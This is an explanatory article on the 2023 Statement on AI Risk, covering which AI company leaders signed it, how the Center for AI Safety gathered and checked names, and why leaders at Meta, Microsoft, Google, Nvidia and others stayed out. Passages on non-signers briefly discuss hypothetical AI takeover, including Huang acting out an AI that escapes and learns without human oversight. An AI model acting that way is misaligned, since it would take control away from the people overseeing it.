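# Which AI Companies' Executives Signed the 2023 Extinction Statement and Which Stayed Out

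## The one-sentence statement and how its signatures were gathered

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about human extinction, was published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are frontier companies, meaning that they train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Senior people at Microsoft also signed. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, signed, nor did the leaders of Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

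The industry may have split this way because of commercial interest, with leaders deciding whether to sign based on what their company stood to gain or lose from talk of extinction and from the rules that might follow. Another possible explanation is that the signers believed the danger was real and those who stayed out did not. Company culture and personal networks may also explain the split, since people at some companies may have discussed the danger for years and known those who were collecting names. How well we can judge between these explanations from the signatures depends on what the signers agreed to and who had the chance to sign.

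### The text and what it leaves open

The full statement is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Researchers who worry in private can each assume that few others share their concern, and a public list of names corrects that assumption.

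The statement recommends that the world make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It assumes that the risk exists and is large enough to warrant action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), published the same day by Germany's international broadcaster, listed what the statement leaves out: what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them and who should do it. The statement also gives no date.

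The statement gives no probability of extinction, so a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks it is. With about eight billion people alive, a signer who puts the chance at 1% expects 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and one who puts it at 50% expects four billion. Either figure is reason enough to rank AI with pandemics, so both can sign honestly. But the signer at 50% has a strong reason to stop building the technology, while the signer at 1% might decide that the medicines and wealth are worth the risk and carry on. An executive who signed and went on training larger models therefore did not contradict the statement.

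"Alongside" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site where many people who work on global risks debate), one reader pointed out that the world already neglects pandemics and nuclear weapons, so equal treatment would not be very reassuring.

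Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but wrote two days after its release, in a blog post titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the text as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he called "a really low bar", and he conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Schneier ran no AI company, and his mistake is not evidence of what Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic believed, but it shows that an intelligent person could sign without believing in the extinction risk. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI argued that wording like this was bound to create alarm, so its drafters should spell out what they feared.

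### The pause letter of March 2023

The vagueness was deliberate, and an earlier letter helps to explain it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, for at least six months. The letter also recommended outside audits and the tracking of very large computing facilities. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, along with more than 1,000 others at first and eventually more than 30,000. Roose noted that few signatories came from the leading AI companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) recalled this remark with some amusement in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, when Altman signed the 22-word statement.

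A chief executive who signed the March text would have had to halt a training run or explain in public why the company was carrying on. The May text contained no commitment that a signer could break. Meyer, who wrote for Fortune, thought the lack of detail "a big draw" for Altman and for Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it committed them to no action that might narrow their choices later. Several people outside the biggest companies signed both texts, with or without the call for a pause, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI. Removing the pause seems to have been the main reason that leaders of frontier companies signed in May, although other things had also changed by then. Musk was not among the signers, and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had left Google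 and begun to speak out.

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short because they "didn’t want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. They hoped to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which dangers were real or what to do about them. He told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details", and he hoped that the short one would prompt others to think about policy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Statement on AI Extinction* argued that the more a text contains, the likelier it is that someone whose name you want will disagree with part of it. Keeping the statement short got CAIS a very broad list of signatories, but each name on it conveys little.

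### How CAIS collected and checked the names

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement. He testified that for most of his time in the field, extinction risk had been a taboo subject and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

Before the launch, the organisers first showed the text to a few high-profile AI experts, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. He did not name the companies or say who shared it there. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then checked each signer "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

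After the launch, anyone could apply to sign through a form below the list. The form asked for a full name, work email address, job title and affiliation, and had a box for AI scientists to tick. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then sent each applicant a verification email. New names were slow to appear at first, and one LessWrong reader complained that none had been added since at least a day before the announcement. Someone helping the organisers replied that a team was working through the applications. The helper said the process was slow because CAIS published only the names of sufficiently prominent people, some applicants overlooked the verification email, and some submissions looked fake. The published list is therefore CAIS's selection from those who applied, and its length doesn't measure total support.

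CAIS also kept editing the list. It identifies two signers as co-founders of xAI, Musk's AI company, which he did not announce until July 2023. Readers have to rely on the press release and that week's newspapers to see who had signed on the first day.

Hendrycks described the release to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. He said people wrongly imagined that there were only "a handful of doomers". Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC, likewise wrote that CAIS had convinced major industry players to go public. Hendrycks had an interest in this version, since it presents each signature as the disclosure of a long-held conviction. It fits Krueger's account of the taboo, but it fits Altman less well because he had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that month that if the technology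 goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

### People signed, and companies did not

Each entry on the list gives a person's name, job title and employer, and the Center for AI Safety sorted the entries into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei are in the first group, and Altman is in the second. No company appears as a signer, and the form had no place for one. The signature of Microsoft's chief technology officer therefore does not make Microsoft a signer. Likewise, a company with no leader on the list did not, as a company, refuse to sign.

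A chief executive's personal signature does not bind the company's board, and a successor can ignore it. But the job titles were much of the reason the signatures mattered, and readers quickly took personal signatures for company positions. Vincent's report includes the line "the world’s biggest creators of artificial intelligence are screaming in unison". It also quotes Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI company Conjecture, as saying that people in the industry had now stated explicitly that they wanted regulation. The 22-word statement does not mention regulation, though Altman had separately asked for it in the Senate.

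### What a signature cost

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a person's views because it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold them. For example, a maker of reliable washing machines can offer ten years of free repairs for very little, while a maker of bad ones would go broke, so buyers can learn something from the offer that they couldn't learn from an advertisement. Let *b* be what a person gains from the act, *c₁* its cost to someone who holds the view, and *c₂* its cost to someone who does not. The act separates the two groups only when *c₁* < *b* < *c₂*, in which case people who hold the view act and the others don't.

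The March letter nearly met that condition for heads of AI companies. An executive who thought extinction risk was nonsense would have given up six months of progress for some good press. One who thought it serious would at least have gained some safety, though perhaps not enough if rivals had carried on. For the statement in May, *c₁* and *c₂* were both close to zero, because signers spent no money, delayed no product and endorsed no law. Anyone who expected even a small benefit could sign, whatever they believed. Possible benefits included a reputation for responsibility and the flattering suggestion that one's product was powerful enough to end the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that the warning was a marketing ploy.

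Signing carried some risk. If Krueger is right about the taboo, a scientist who warned of extinction alone in 2015 took a real risk, and a chief executive who does so invites awkward questions from customers and regulators. But 350 people speaking at once share the embarrassment, and Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, headed the list. A commenter on LessWrong called the signatures a "credible signal" because nobody could now deny having signed, but then conceded that signers could still back out or play down their part. Schneier did so within two days. A signature might harm a signer later if people hold them to it, but no signer could have been sure of that in May 2023.

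If signing is easy and brings some credit, a person who is asked and declines probably has a reason, such as disbelief, a company rule, dislike of the organisers or worry about the laws that might follow. We can't infer anything from the missing name of someone who was never asked.

No public evidence shows whether anyone asked the leaders of Meta, Amazon, Apple or Nvidia to sign. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum thread asked the organisers whether they had relied on personal contacts who did not reach some companies, or whether some companies had forbidden their staff to sign. No reply from CAIS has come to light. Other readers wondered whether CAIS had asked Musk, who had signed the March open letter, and guessed that it had not because he was too controversial.

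The only indirect evidence of who was asked to sign concerns Meta. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed", but did not write this about Amazon, Apple or Nvidia. It might have done so because Meta's leaders had refused, or only because it had noticed that their names were missing. The later list includes a research scientist at Meta AI, so the statement reached someone there, and if Meta had a rule against signing, it did not stop that person. The scientist may have used the public form, which was also open to executives. Not having been asked therefore better explains why a name was missing on 30 May 2023 than why it was still missing in 2024, although chief executives rarely fill in web forms unprompted, and a late signature would have drawn very little attention.

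## Who signed at each AI company

The official list of signers changed over time. The Internet Archive's copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, contains about 375 names, and by October 2024 the page had almost 700. Most signers were academics, as a commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out at the time. Together, the two copies list 26 founders, chief officers, presidents and vice-presidents of the better-known companies that build AI models. OpenAI board member Adam D'Angelo, whose main job was running the question-and-answer website Quora, also signed.

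| Company | Signer | Office given on the list | On the list by 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes |
| | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Yes |
| | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Yes |
| | John Schulman | Co-founder | Yes |
| | Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder | No |
| | Srinivas Narayanan | Vice-president, engineering | No |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Board member; chief executive of Quora | Yes |
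| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Yes |
| | Daniela Amodei | President | Yes |
| | Jared Kaplan | Co-founder | Yes |
| | Chris Olah | Co-founder | Yes |
| | Sam McCandlish | Co-founder | Yes |
| | Tom Brown | Co-founder | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive | Yes |
| | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Yes |
| | Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer | Yes |
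| | Vijay Bolina | Chief information security officer | Yes |
| Google | James Manyika | Senior vice-president, research, technology and society | Yes |
| | Marian Rogers Croak | Vice-president, responsible AI | Yes |
| | Jay Yagnik | Vice-president, AI research | No |
| | Yossi Matias | Vice-president, engineering and research | No |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer | Yes |
| | Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer | Yes |
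| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive | Yes |
| Stability AI | Emad Mostaque | Chief executive | Yes |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder | No |
| | Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Co-founder | No |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.)

SiliconANGLE's *Coalition of AI leaders sees ‘societal-scale risks’ from the technology’s misuse* (2023) reported on launch day that Anthropic's co-founders were among the signers. Six of the seven are on the list, but Jack Clark's name does not appear. Neither copy of the list includes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who founded the company with Altman, Sutskever, Musk and others.

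All three founders of DeepMind signed. Hassabis and Legg were still running it, by then as part of Google. Suleyman had left and started the chatbot company Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Neither Hoffman nor Simonyan is on the list. The six senior signers from Microsoft and the rest of Google all worked in research, engineering or responsible AI, and none ran a sales, finance or cloud business.

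The signers below the top rank included both safety researchers and people who built and sold the models. Jan Leike at OpenAI and Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind led teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Nicholas Joseph and Mark Chen worked on making models more capable. Joseph led Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and Chen was head of frontiers research at OpenAI. Tris Warkentin directed product management at Google DeepMind, and one of OpenAI's later signers worked on its "go to market" staff, which brings products to customers.

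### Names behind the "Show More" button

Both stored copies of the list end in a "Show More" button, so they may be missing names that the page loaded only after a click. Someone who doesn't appear in them may still have signed.

The button can hide many signatories, so some saved copies of the Center for AI Safety's page are incomplete. A copy from January 2026 stops after 50 names, and the only people from Anthropic among them are Dario and Daniela Amodei. It omits Kaplan, Olah, McCandlish and Brown, who also signed. A 2024 printout includes Kaplan and Olah but omits McCandlish, Brown, and Google's Yagnik and Matias. All six are in the longer copy from October 2024.

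We can be fairly confident that the copy of the list from 31 May 2023 is nearly complete. SiliconANGLE reported more than 375 signers on 30 May, very close to the number of names in that copy, so few can be missing unless CAIS added many people overnight. No similar check exists for October 2024, when the true total could have been well above 700.

### What changed after the first day

Between May 2023 and October 2024, the list of signatories nearly doubled, but xAI was the only new company with a senior leader on it. Zaremba, Narayanan, Yagnik and Matias also joined, but they came from OpenAI and Google, where other leaders had signed before the launch.

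Bill Gates was the most famous business figure among the late signatories. He co-founded Microsoft in 1975 but left its board in 2020, and CAIS lists him under Gates Ventures, his private office. He had no part in running Microsoft when he signed, so Scott's and Horvitz's signatures are better evidence of what its leadership thought.

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. That was almost twelve weeks before the statement and also before the pause letter he signed later in March. He announced the company publicly on 12 July, six weeks after the statement's launch. In May, Musk was xAI's sole director, and the company had announced no staff who could have signed on its behalf.

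International Business Times' *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* named eleven team members besides Musk, two of whom, Babuschkin and Wu, are on the list of signatories. They had a close connection to the statement's organisers, since xAI's website named Hendrycks of CAIS as an adviser, according to Pastis (2023), *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* Hendrycks took a token salary of one dollar and no stake in the company. Neither Babuschkin nor Wu is in the copy of the list from 31 May 2023, so they probably signed between then and the weeks around xAI's launch, when readers of an online forum noticed both names.

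Musk's own name is in neither copy. In Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023), Hendrycks said that CAIS had invited Musk and hoped he would sign that week. Musk had been warning about AI in public since at least 2014, so we can infer very little about the xAI chief executive's beliefs from his missing signature.

Des Browne, a member of the British House of Lords, is in the May 2023 copy but not in the October 2024 one. He may have withdrawn, or his entry may have moved behind the button.

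Most of the job titles are out of date. CAIS updated the entry for Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister in 2023, but left nearly all the others unchanged. The January 2026 copy still lists Murati as OpenAI's chief technology officer, a post she left in 2024, and Babuschkin as a co-founder of xAI, with no indication that he had left. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he resigned in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports AI safety. Schulman, still listed as a co-founder of OpenAI, was chief scientist of Thinking Machines by July 2026. His new title appears on a later statement by AI company staff, whose signatures the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*.

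Suleyman signed the extinction statement as chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up that competed with Microsoft. He left in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Counting him as a Microsoft signatory would make the company look more willing to sign in 2023 than it was.

### Three rules for counting a company as a signer

Only individuals could sign the statement, so the claim that Microsoft signed and Meta did not depends on whose signature counts for a company. The strictest plausible rule requires the chief executive's signature, a looser one accepts any senior leader's, and the loosest accepts any employee's. The choice of rule substantially changes which companies count as having signed.

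| Company | Chief executive on the list | Any senior leader on the list | Entries, 31 May 2023 | Entries, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 16 | 30 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 33 | 64 |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Stability AI | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Google, outside DeepMind | Not found | Yes | 5 | 22 |
| Microsoft | Not found | Yes | 2 | 7 |
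| xAI | Not found | Yes, added later | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | Not found | Not found | 0 | 2 |
| IBM | Not found | Not found | 0 | 2 |
| ByteDance | Not found | Not found | 0 | 1 |
| SenseTime | Not found | Not found | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns count every entry that lists the company as an employer, including people who also held a university post. OpenAI's figures include D'Angelo, Google's 2024 figure includes a retired engineer, and Microsoft's includes someone at its subsidiary Nuance. The figures can still be too low. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he signed, but his entry lists only the University of Texas.

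If a company counts as a signatory only when its chief executive signed, Microsoft and Google drop out, because Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai are not on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI and Stability AI remain. Google DeepMind was a subsidiary and the other four were private companies, so this rule separates AI laboratories from large publicly traded corporations.

Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but DeepMind belongs to Google, which belongs to Alphabet. If we treat Alphabet as one company, Hassabis is the head of a division, and Alphabet doesn't count as a company whose chief executive signed.

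The rule also covers several much smaller firms. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, Marc Warner of the British company Faculty and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company Silo AI had all signed by 31 May 2023. Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of the German defence company Helsing, signed later. Journalists rarely mention these people when describing how the industry split, which suggests that they were also applying an unstated rule about which companies were important enough to count.

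If a company counts as signing when any senior leader signed, Microsoft and Google are in and Meta is out. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used this rule for companies in its press release, which listed "executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic" among the signers. Elsewhere the release named the chief executives of the "top AI labs", who were Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. A reader could easily combine the two lines and think that the heads of all five companies had signed. Meyer avoided this in Fortune by naming Scott as Microsoft's signer and giving his job title.

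I'm wary of treating the five companies as equal, because a vice-president's signature means less than one from someone who can set company policy.

**Counting any employee's signature** adds Meta, IBM, ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) and SenseTime (a Chinese company known for image recognition), though none of the four had an entry on 31 May 2023. IBM's signers were a research scientist and a senior member of its technical staff, ByteDance's was a research scientist, and SenseTime's was a research director. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia still have no signers in the stored text.

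One signature is weak evidence about a company with tens of thousands of staff, so the number of entries is more informative when compared with company size. Anthropic, a start-up with at most a couple of hundred staff, had ten entries on 31 May 2023, while Microsoft, with more than 200,000 employees, had two.

Between the two copies, the list grew by a factor of about 1.8. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew at roughly the same rate, and Anthropic's grew more slowly, but Google's entries outside DeepMind went from 5 to 22 and Microsoft's from 2 to 7. A likely reason is that the organisers reached people at the laboratories before the launch, while many people at the larger companies heard about the statement from the news and used the public form. This explanation is tentative because the numbers are small and CAIS chose which names to publish. If it is right, the first day's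 list understated how many people at the big companies were willing to sign.

### The two signers at Meta

The choice of rule matters most for Meta, because CAIS singled it out for its absence. The October 2024 copy of the list includes two people who worked there. Felix Juefei Xu was a research scientist at Meta AI, the company's AI research group. Angie French was a director of marketing science, and CAIS listed her under "AI Scientists", a category that signatories chose for themselves.

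Neither of them led the company or its AI research. At a company of Meta's size, director is a middle rank below vice-president, and many people hold it. Where we draw the line for senior leaders affects which companies count. If we drew it one rank lower, at director, French would put Meta among the companies whose leaders signed, and SenseTime's research director would do the same for SenseTime. That result would be misleading for Meta, because a marketing director has no say over which models the company trains or releases. We want to know whether people with power over a company's AI work signed the statement, and job titles are only a rough guide to that.

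"We asked many Meta employees to sign," Hendrycks said in the Insurance Journal report, which added that Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CAIS therefore reached people at Meta before the launch, but none of them was on the list the day after. Hendrycks did not say how many employees CAIS asked, whether they were senior, or what reasons they gave. His statement contradicts some readers' suggestion that the organisers had no contacts at Meta, though CAIS may never have approached Mark Zuckerberg.

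## Who did not sign, and what they said

Some people refused to sign and explained why. Others said nothing, and in many cases there is no evidence that CAIS contacted them. We learn most from people who read the 22-word statement and publicly objected to it. Someone who knew about the statement and ignored it may have disagreed with it, or may only have been following legal advice.

An absence counts as a refusal only if the person publicly objected to the statement itself, since someone can dislike talk of extinction without having seen the text. Leaders count as silent if they almost certainly knew about the statement, because close colleagues signed it or CAIS approached their company, but did not respond to it in public. Everyone else is listed as "not known to have been asked", a label that could be wrong in any single case. CAIS has disclosed unsuccessful approaches only to Musk and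 to employees of Meta.

| Leader in 2023 | Kind of absence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | Refusal with a stated reason | Strong: he answered the statement on the day it came out |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, Meta | Silence | Moderate: CAIS approached Meta staff, but perhaps not him |
| Nick Clegg, president of global affairs, Meta | Silence | Moderate: he dismissed such warnings in July without naming the statement |
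| Satya Nadella, chief executive, Microsoft | Silence | Moderate: two senior colleagues signed |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | Silence | Moderate: several senior colleagues signed |
| Aidan Gomez, chief executive, Cohere | Not known to have been asked | Weak on whether CAIS contacted him, strong on his disagreement |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive, Nvidia | Not known to have been asked | Weak on contact, fairly strong on his lack of worry |
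| The chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Hugging Face and IBM | Not known to have been asked | Weak on everything |

LeCun is the only person in the table known to have responded directly to the statement. The others who spoke in 2023 talked about the dangers of AI in general, so we have to guess from those remarks what they thought of the statement.

### Meta

Meta's absence made the news on the first day because CAIS had pointed it out. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, called Meta "a notable absentee" and linked this to its recent messages that fears about AI might be overblown. The Decoder's *Existential risk* named LeCun and Meta in a subheading.

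LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* noted that his two fellow winners signed and he did not. On 30 May he replied on Twitter that superhuman AI did not exist yet and that discussing how to make it safe was premature. Mobile World Live quoted another post from that period, in which he wrote that AI researchers mostly react to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming".

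He gave a longer answer two weeks later at a press event in Paris, where he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, LeCun granted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He thought the fear of a takeover came from people projecting human nature onto machines. He said an AI system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and engineers who realised a design was unsafe could choose not to build it. He also opposed rules that would keep research "under lock and key".

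LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible, but he disagreed with the signers about how soon it would come and how hard it would be to control. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared worries about people using AI for cyberattacks or lethal pathogens to the plots of James Bond villains, and said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". The signers could agree with that remark about current systems, because CAIS had presented the statement as a warning about future ones.

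Zuckerberg was more cautious than his chief scientist. His fullest comments that summer are in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview of more than two and a half hours. They discussed Apple's $3,500 headset, which Apple announced on 5 June, so they spoke at least six days after the Center for AI Safety released the statement. Fridman had signed it, according to the center's list from 31 May. He asked whether Zuckerberg worried about existential risk in the same way as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety researcher who had also signed. Neither Fridman nor Zuckerberg mentioned the statement.

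Zuckerberg answered that he had thought about the concern, as you have to when serious people raise one that grave about your work. He had concluded, "for now", that his company's models were a long way from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought new risks would appear once the industry got a couple of steps closer, and that people should consider them more carefully then. Until that point, he worried that focusing on "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, would lead people to do a worse job on fraud and scams, which were almost certain to get worse as AI tools spread.

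He also separated intelligence, the ability to think and predict, from autonomy, the ability to act on one's own goals. In his account of the human brain, the neocortex does the thinking but serves older, simpler parts that supply the impulses. A very intelligent AI system might serve people in the same way, as another layer of neocortex. A virus, by contrast, has almost no intelligence, yet it spreads by itself and can do enormous harm. He concluded that policymakers should let companies build intelligent systems and concentrate on governing how much autonomy those systems get.

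This argument would weaken the case for alarm if companies could sell intelligence without autonomy. I doubt they can keep the two apart for long, because a customer who wants an AI system to do a week's work has to let it make decisions along the way. Zuckerberg called them only "somewhat separable" and admitted that governing autonomy was an unsolved research problem. His view therefore depends on companies withholding something their customers want.

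Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, spoke for Meta on BBC radio on 19 July, defending its recent release of Llama 2, an open-weight model. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…*, quoted him as saying that many existential warnings concerned models that "don't currently exist", ones that could think for themselves and reproduce. He described current models as giant auto-fill tools that guess the next word. The day before, more than 1,300 experts had also tried to calm fears of "evil robot overlords". Clegg did not discuss the statement, and his remarks about Llama 2 are weak evidence of what he expected from its successors.

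No confirmed remark from that summer by Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research group, bears on the statement.

### Nadella and Pichai

Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai did not sign, although people who reported to them did. The journalist Garrison Lovely has collected what Nadella, Pichai and other technology executives said about existential risk.

In June 2023 an interviewer from WIRED asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would arrive. Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He said the industrial revolution had taken a long time to reach the parts of the world where he grew up, and he wanted something bigger that would reach everyone. He described eight billion people living in abundance as "a fantastic world to live in".

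Nadella had sounded different in February, when a CBS interviewer asked about warnings that AI could mean "lights out for humanity". He replied that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, so the way to deal with it was to make sure it never did. He suggested using powerful models first where humans were "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. The two answers are compatible, since AGI could arrive and stay under control. Someone who held both views could have sincerely signed the statement, which roughly asks for the prevention of a runaway system. So I don't read Nadella's absence as disbelief, although the June interview shows that he didn't want to spend his time on the danger.

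Pichai came closer to the signers' language than anyone else in the table. When CBS reporter Scott Pelley asked him about the downsides of AI in April 2023, he said that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". Pelley's voice-over then explained that Pichai meant control over disinformation and fake images, a much smaller worry, but it's unclear whether that is what Pichai meant. He said it six weeks before the statement came out, so it can't be a response to it.

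A chief executive's silence was not necessarily a "no". At a Yale event for chief executives that June, 42% of the 119 people surveyed, or about fifty, said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, as Taylor reported in the article on LeCun. The group surveyed included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried. The published percentages don't show how any individual answered, but hardly any heads of large companies outside technology appear on the CAIS list, so quite a few executives evidently had the worry and didn't sign.

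Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who argued for AI regulation in the Senate that May, was also not among the first-day signatories, according to The Decoder. He had signed the March pause letter, though CIO Dive reported that he told senators he took it "spiritually not literally". His absence in May is not good evidence that he was unconcerned about AI.

### Cohere, Nvidia and the rest

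Aidan Gomez, who used to work at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, is chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian start-up that sells language models to businesses. Among the leaders not known to have been asked to sign, he had the clearest views. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our…’* (Mollman, 2023) summarised an interview he gave to the Financial Times about two weeks after the statement's release, in which he complained that debates about AI and human extinction wasted people's time and attention.

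Gomez criticised the March letter because he thought nobody could put its pause into practice, and he considered an AI takeover exceptionally improbable. He worried instead that fake social media accounts could make it look as if everyone agreed on something, and that people, being "herd animals", would tend to follow. He wanted platforms to verify that users are human, and he wanted no one to get medical advice from a chatbot without a doctor's oversight. In November, Bloomberg (2023) reported a letter in which Gomez dismissed "fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators" and said they had not distracted his company. The same letter criticised rivals' deals with cloud providers, so he was partly advertising his own company. But he had said much the same in June, and it is hard to imagine him signing if CAIS had asked.

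Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips that most large AI models run on. The New Yorker published Stephen Witt's profile of Huang in November 2023, almost six months after the statement. Witt told Huang that a video of a robot sorting blocks had made human obsolescence feel near. Huang replied that he knew how the technology worked, that it was no different from a microwave oven, and that he had never worried about it, "not once". When an audience member asked him about risks later that day, he acted out a doomsday AI that escapes, learns by itself and presses buttons, then said that no AI should learn "without a human in the loop". He also predicted that AI would be able to reason within two to three years.

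Huang's answers are a little hard to reconcile, because an AI system as harmless as a microwave wouldn't need a human to watch it learn. Perhaps he thought the danger was real in principle but easy to avoid in practice, which would put him close to LeCun's view. He didn't discuss the statement with Witt, and he may never have read it.

CIO Dive reported on launch day that nobody had signed from Amazon or its AI partner Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open-weight models. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told the Lex Fridman Podcast in December that powerful AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us. Andy Jassy had replaced him as chief executive in 2021. We can't tell from Bezos's comment what he thought of the statement, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could say the same thing and still want governments to work on that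 risk.

No public reply to the statement is known from Jassy, Tim Cook of Apple, Arvind Krishna of IBM or Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) might have passed some of them over because it did not see their companies as leading AI labs. Its press release gave most prominence to famous scientists and the heads of the "top AI labs", and Apple, for one, had no well-known chatbot or language model at the time.

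### The argument that the worry was premature

LeCun, Zuckerberg and Clegg all relied on versions of one argument, and LeCun gave the fullest. It goes roughly like this:

1. No AI system that could wipe out humanity exists.
2. Nobody knows how to design one.
3. Engineers can't work out how to make a machine safe before they have at least a basic design for it.
4. Once they have a design, there will be enough time to make it safe, by fixing problems as they appear.
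5. So it is premature to make extinction risk a global priority.

LeCun wrote in his own posts that arguments about the risks of human-level AI were premature until someone had a basic design and basic demonstrations of a system that could credibly reach that level. His conclusion depends on there being enough time between the design and the danger, an assumption he introduces through comparisons with aircraft. If that time might be too short, waiting for the design is a mistake.

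The signers accepted that no such system existed. The Center for AI Safety's press release referred to "advanced, future AI systems", and in it Hendrycks argued that the world should prepare early. He pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and said we needed the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb. These comparisons are weaker than they seem, because in both cases the experts already knew the basic mechanism. Virologists had studied earlier pandemics, and physicists had seen an atom split before they began to worry about a bomb, but LeCun's complaint was that AI researchers had no comparable knowledge.

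An argument based on today's AI also has to be rechecked every year. Zuckerberg acknowledged this when he promised to think harder about the danger as superintelligence came closer. Fortune (2026) reported that Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist in July 2026, co-signed a request that the US government help build tools for slowing AI down.

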